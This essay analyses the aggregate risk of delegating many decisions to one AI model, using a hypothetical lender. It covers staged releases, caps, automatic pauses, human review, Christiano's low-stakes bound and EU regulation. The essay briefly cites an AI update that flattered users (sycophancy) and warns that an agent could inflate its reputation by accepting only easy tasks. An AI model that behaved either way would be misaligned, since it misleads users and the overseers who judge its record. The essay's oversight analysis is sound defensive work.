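A carrier runs out of trucks, but no similar shortage stops a faulty model from raising four million credit limits. The lender therefore has to impose its own restrictions on the system.

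### Releasing a change in stages

If an update sets 15% of credit limits wrongly and reaches all four million accounts at once, 600,000 customers get the wrong limit, and 100 reviewers who each correct 40 cases a day need 150 working days to fix them. If the update first goes to a random 1% of accounts, 6,000 customers get the wrong limit and the reviewers need a day and a half. Because a hundredth as many customers wait a hundredth as long on average, the total waiting time falls to a ten-thousandth.

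The first stage has to last longer than the lender takes to notice a fault. A fault this large would show up in a check of a few hundred decisions, so a day or two is enough. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users by its second day, but the company did not notice a problem until the fourth.

The first stage can miss smaller faults. If the update misjudges only seasonal workers, who make up 1% of customers, the first stage produces 60 wrong limits among 40,000 accounts. An ordinary error rate of 1% already produces about 400 other wrong limits, so the lender would have to check seasonal workers separately to notice the fault. Bad debts may take a year to appear. If the update saves $2 million a year, a year-long trial would give up nearly all of that, compared with about $77,000 in delayed savings for a two-week trial.

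After the full release, the lender keeps a random 1% of accounts on the old system as a comparison group, so it can continue monitoring the update without delaying it for everyone else. If missed payments then rise from 2% to 3% in both groups, a recession is a likelier cause than the update. If they rise only under the new system, the update is probably the cause. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 3,800 customers in each group, and the smaller group has 40,000. The comparison fails if both systems use the same broken data feed, because both then make errors at the same time.

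The lender must maintain two systems, and if the update is an improvement, customers in the comparison group get worse decisions. Running two versions is also risky. Knight Capital's losses began because one of its eight servers still had old code. But a lender can return to the old system far more easily if it is still running.

### Caps, pauses and staff

A cap limits the damage even if nobody can estimate how likely a fault is or identify its cause. In the earlier stress test, a fault in the income data led to $1.2 billion of extra credit and a loss of $30 million. If the system may add no more than $100 million of credit a month without a manager's approval, one month of the fault would cost at most $2.5 million on the same assumptions. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the cap reduces the reach of a harmful action.

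A cap that is too low makes good customers wait when business is busy. A cap on added credit does not help customers whose credit limits are set too low, and a cap on the net change misses a fault that raises half of the credit limits and lowers the rest. A cap on the number of accounts changed catches both problems, but a slow fault can stay below any cap for months.

An automatic pause stops the system when its output looks unusual. If the model normally raises 3% of limits and handles accounts in random order, about 300 of the first 10,000 customers should get an increase, give or take 17. A rule that stops the system if it reaches 400 increases within those first 10,000 would almost never trigger by chance. The income fault, which raises 15% of limits, would trigger it after about 2,700 of the four million accounts.

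Pausing is easy for credit limits because the old ones stay in force. It is harder when doing nothing also causes harm, as when software approves medical treatment. A pause may also stop a system that is working correctly, such as a good model that cuts many credit limits at the start of a recession. Like a market circuit breaker, a pause doesn't fix the cause, so someone has to respond to the alarm.

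The lender can set its caps according to how many errors its staff can correct. Twenty reviewers who each handle 40 cases a day can correct 16,000 errors in 20 working days. If the lender expects a fault to affect at most 15% of the accounts it reaches, the system should change no more than about 100,000 accounts between checks. Keeping reviewers reduces the savings from automation, but in months with few errors to correct they can check random samples, which keeps them in practice and gives the lender a regular audit.

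Many of these measures require control over the system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. They argue that an organisation has fewer controls of its own in each setting than in the one before. A lender that buys credit scores also has limited control. It can pause its own model at once, but it can't make a credit bureau release an update in stages. It can ask for staged releases in the contract, or compare a sample of new scores with the old ones before using them.

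### One repair for every decision

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to remove from a single algorithm, which is a serious argument for sharing one. If ten lenders have separate models with the same bias, they need ten repairs, and the slowest may take years, whereas one repair to a shared model removes the bias from all their future decisions.

A bad repair also reaches every decision. Suppose each repair has a 2% chance of introducing a serious new fault. If ten lenders share a model, there is a 2% chance that all their customers suffer at once. If each lender has its own model, the chance that at least one repair goes wrong is 18%, but usually only one lender's customers suffer, and they can apply elsewhere. The average number of people affected is the same. Bad changes are a real danger. The Equifax error began with a change to a server's code, and Knight Capital's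 staff made its losses worse while trying to stop them.

The argument for a shared model is strongest when the bias is known and steady, because every day of delay harms more people and the lenders can measure whether the repair works. The argument is weaker for a rare fault that nobody has found, because a shared model spreads the fault everywhere before anyone can start repairing it.

Lenders that share a model can keep most of the advantage by releasing repairs in stages as well. If the model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a day, testing the repair on 1% of decisions for two days means about 2,000 more wrong refusals. The delay is worth accepting if a bad repair could affect hundreds of thousands of customers. If a two-day delay would do too much harm, the lenders can switch the model off while they test the repair, provided they still have enough staff to make the decisions themselves.

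## Does ranking decisions one by one miss the aggregate risk?

Suppose the imaginary lender is choosing which of two kinds of decision to hand to AI first. It sets a million credit limits a year, and a wrong one costs $100. It also makes 200 business-loan decisions a year, and a wrong one costs $250,000. The credit-limit model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes half of its decisions wrong, while errors on business loans are independent of one another.

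| | Credit limits | Business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Cost of one error | $100 | $250,000 |
| Average error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $50 million | $2.5 million |

A manager who ranks decisions by the cost of one error would delegate the credit limits first, because a bad business loan costs 2,500 times as much as a bad limit. Ranking by expected shortfall reverses the order, because in its worst years the lender makes about ten bad business loans instead of the usual four, but sets about 500,000 wrong credit limits instead of 5,000.

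### How easily the order changes

The $50 million figure applies only if the fault lasts all year. If the lender stops it after a week, that week costs about $1 million and ordinary errors add about $500,000 over the rest of the year. The worst 1% of years then average about $1.5 million, less than for the business loans, so the simple ranking is right. The two classes have equal averages if the fault lasts about 15 days.

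The business loans may share errors too, especially if one model judges them all. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each year of misjudging commercial property so badly that half of the loan decisions are wrong, while the average error rate stays at 2%. Losses in the worst 1% of years would then average $25 million. If the fault affected only a fifth of the loans, they would average $10 million. The lender might also take much longer to notice the fault, because it makes only about four business loans a week and a bad one can take years to default.

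A rough formula covers all these cases:

cost of a shared fault = decisions per day × days until someone stops it × share that go wrong × cost of one error

Ranking decisions by stakes is based only on the cost of each error. If the delays and the share of wrong decisions are equal, a shared fault costs twice as much in credit limits as in business loans, because there are 5,000 times as many credit-limit decisions and each error costs 1/2,500 as much.

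The simple ranking is sound if errors are close to independent, since the worst years for credit limits would then average only $1.03 million. It is also sound if the lender can reliably stop a shared fault before it affects many decisions, or if the classes differ much more in the cost of one error than in the other three factors combined. In each case, total harm must also stay roughly proportional to the number of errors, which it won't if errors overwhelm the staff who correct them or exhaust the lender's capital. Even when errors are independent, the lender has to multiply by volume to find each class's average cost, which happens to be the same across the classes here.

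### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano's definition of low stakes, which concerns any small number of decisions, already includes volume and delay. In the formal version, an AI system receives T inputs one after another and gives an output for each. Christiano writes ρ for the most that any one output can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves as intended from then on. This ρ measures stakes and is unrelated to the error correlation that shares its letter. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than:

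O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor". ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and Christiano considers the bound meaningful only if this is small compared with everything at stake. For the credit limits, ρ is $100. If retraining takes a week, k is about 19,000 and ρk is about $1.9 million. If it takes a year, ρk is $100 million. For the business loans, ρk is about $1 million with a week's delay and $50 million with a year's. The credit limits therefore have the *higher* stakes in Christiano's sense when the delays are equal.

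Because of the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision eventually becomes small. For the lender, ignoring the constant, the bound is lower than the total at stake only once T exceeds k². With weekly retraining, that takes about 370 million decisions, or 370 years. The real shortfall could be much smaller, since the bound is an upper limit, but the bound doesn't rule out a large shortfall next year.

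The argument for the bound also depends on having an objective that measures exactly how good each output is. With such an objective, a standard theorem guarantees a similar bound for convex training problems, which are mathematically simple. Training a neural network is not convex, and Christiano expects a comparable result there but has no proof. An exact objective is also unrealistic when a decision's consequences take years to appear. Christiano devised the setting to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective to train AI on, not to advise organisations on what to delegate.

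Retraining corrects only mistakes that someone can recognise, so even fast retraining doesn't address Christiano's other worry, that things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. If the lender's model cut credit limits in one region by 0.5% a month, each month's change might look harmless, but after five years the limits would be 26% lower.

### What existing schemes count

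Some guidance treats high volume as a reason to delegate decisions to AI. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) suggests that AI may work independently on "high-volume, low-risk tasks" because this is more efficient. That is sensible if the combined risk of all the tasks is low, but not if someone has assessed only the risk of a single task.

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task, including its complexity, duration, cost, criticality, reversibility and verifiability, but not the number of times one system will repeat it. For routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility, they would let agents hold standing permissions, so that nobody has to approve each action. They also warn that relying on too few models makes failures more correlated, and they want organisations to check the combined effect of many individual permissions. They therefore recognise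 the aggregate risk, but under their framework a task can qualify as low-stakes however often it is repeated.

A task's criticality depends on how the lender defines the task. The same work by the same model has low criticality if the task is "review this account" and high criticality if it is "set every credit limit." Tomašev and colleagues distinguish fine-grained requests from coarse-grained ones, so a careful user of their framework could choose the broader description.

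The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists four levels: prohibited uses, high-risk uses, uses that require transparency, and the rest, which the Act leaves unregulated. The rules for most high-risk uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud. It would probably cover the lender's credit-limit model but not its model for blocking cards after suspicious payments, even if both depended on the same data feed.

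The Act doesn't grade decisions one at a time, since a high-risk label applies to every decision a system makes. But a lender with 500 customers gets the same label as one with five million. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that sorting by category makes the Act too broad, because it can impose processes that don't suit a particular use, and too narrow, because it can miss risks that nobody foresaw when lawmakers drew up the categories. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to suspend them if they have reason to think there is a risk, which could reduce how long a shared error lasts.

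A separate part of the Act deals with "systemic risk" from general-purpose models, such as large language models. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the amount of training is a poor guide to the damage a model could do, because a smaller model that many institutions rely on could cause more widespread harm than a larger one that few people use. They also criticise the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models, because a model can lose that status when better ones appear even though its users and faults are unchanged.

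The Act's code of practice for these models comes closer to measuring aggregate exposure. It lists reach, speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among features that contribute to systemic risk. But the four risks it specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues regret that large-scale discrimination is not one of them, although developers must still consider it when looking for other systemic risks.

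The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But the user threshold can miss errors shared by smaller platforms. If ten platforms with ten million users each bought the same moderation classifier, a fault in it could affect as many people as a fault on a very large platform, but none of the ten would have the extra duties.

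Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: how large the harm is, whether it exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether it can spread through connected systems. By these criteria, a discriminatory bias can be a systemic risk when it is repeated across millions of decisions, even though a single discriminatory answer is not. The criteria suit the problem well, but they don't provide a way to calculate how much harm a class of decisions could do.

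### In defence of the simple ranking

It may be unfair to assume that people who use the rule grade each decision separately, because several recent proposals grant autonomy for a whole kind of task. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each skill has one of four trust levels. At the lowest, an agent only drafts actions, and at the highest it acts freely and people audit the results later. The same sales agent might assess potential customers without supervision but only draft contract terms. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), people likewise promote an agent skill by skill, on evidence of competence, and demotion is automatic if quality falls. A lender that already grades kinds of task needs to add only volume and detection delay to its criteria.

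Small decisions also provide evidence faster. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many trials without a failure it takes to show that a failure rate is at most ε:

(1 − ε)^N = δ

Here N is the number of independent trials and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 299 correct decisions in a row. The lender makes that many credit-limit decisions in under three hours, but 299 business loans take a year and a half. The lender also has to find out which decisions were correct, which is usually harder for loans. If it reacted to the $50 million figure by delegating business loans first, it would know much less about how its AI performed.

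Keeping people in charge has drawbacks too. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* points out that people, unlike software, get tired and inconsistent. People also share biases and mistakes. Reed and colleagues go too far when they write that correlated behaviour by humans is "always intentional", since neither Knight and Leveson's students nor the hedge funds of August 2007 planned to act alike.

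The aggregate risk may also be modest for now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, judges the risk of simultaneous losses across many clients to be low, or manageable if insurers exclude some of these losses. Its reasons are that most AI deployments are narrow and the market is young, but it expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers and give AI more important tasks.

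### Ranking classes and expanding them gradually

The alternative is to rank whole classes of decisions by the loss a shared fault could cause before someone stops it. The lender would begin with a volume at which it could afford that loss and expand as evidence accumulates. Suppose it can tolerate a $2 million loss from a fault in its credit-limit model. If the fault makes half of the decisions wrong and each wrong decision loses $100, the lender must stop it within 40,000 decisions. If the lender would need three months to notice the fault, it should give the model only about 440 decisions a day, or 16% of the total. If it would need two weeks, it can delegate all of them. Faster detection therefore lets the lender safely delegate more, even if the model does not improve.

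Classes of decisions that share a model or data feed need a joint limit. Nagaraj and Lee propose grading each agent by how long it works between human checks, how reversible its actions are and how far they reach. They would then set a second limit for the whole fleet, with no discount for diversification when the agents share a model. In their simulations, a coordinated attack strained the fleet's limit while single sessions stayed well within theirs. Similarly, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers price each deployment on its own features and add a charge for the chance that many clients have losses at once.

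Engineers have used similar reasoning for aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that an aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may make tens of millions of flights in service. The tests can't show that the software will never fail over that many flights, but they only need to support confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Six months without failure then support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since developed a formal version for self-driving cars, in which a conservative estimate of future safe operation determines how far each stage may go.

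The method is harder to apply to rare shared faults, because each year counts as only one trial, however many decisions it contains. By the formula above, the lender would need 299 fault-free years to show that the yearly chance of such a fault is at most 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that correlation between repeated actions can only increase the evidence required. It adds that a record under human review may be clean because the reviewer caught the agent's mistakes.

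A good record also loses value when conditions change. In a worked example for self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates that 1,000 scenarios without a failure in one setting are worth about 120 in a new one, even though the new setting has fewer adverse scenarios. A lender should therefore reduce the volume after a major update or at the start of a recession, then increase it again. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for software-writing agents, includes automatic demotion when, for instance, a model upgrade makes results worse.

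Errors themselves can be a reason to cut back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats early incidents as warnings, because an AI agent that builds on its own mistake is more likely to make another. The paper's mathematical model of this effect is a hypothesis. The lender's AI doesn't build on its earlier decisions, but one wrong limit may still be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands.

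Detection delay is easier to test than the chance of a fault. The lender could plant known errors in a sample of proposed limits, keep those limits from taking effect, and time how long its staff take to notice. It would learn far more about its exposure from twenty such drills a year than from another year without incident. The drills would cover only faults that someone had thought to plant, and staff who expected a drill might be unusually alert.

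It is also hard to decide where one class ends and another begins. A manager who wants approval for the credit-limit model could divide its decisions into ten regional classes, each with a tenth of the exposure, but a data fault would still affect all ten. The lender therefore has to group decisions by what could make them fail together, which it may not fully know. It should also be wary of a good record in easy cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and a department could inflate its model's record by testing it on customers with steady salaries.

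Expanding slowly also costs money. Suppose the model normally errs on 0.5% of decisions and the lender's clerks on 1%. Leaving 84% of the decisions with the clerks then causes about 4,200 extra errors a year, which cost $420,000 on top of the clerks' wages. The restriction lowers the loss from a fault from $12.5 million to $2 million, but if the fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, this saves only about $105,000 a year on average. The restriction is worth its cost only if a $12.5 million loss would do further harm to the lender or its customers, such as forcing the lender to close. Otherwise the lender should delegate more and spend the money it saves on faster detection. Leaving some work with people also keeps them in practice, which is why Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that AI could do.

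Even a careful lender can rank only its own classes of decisions. If 50 lenders each keep their exposure to one vendor's model within a safe limit, a fault in the model could hit all of them in the same week, and none could see the total exposure from its own records. A regulator could collect the lenders' exposure figures or have them all run the same stress test. Reed and colleagues report that the Treasury Committee of the UK's House of Commons has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.
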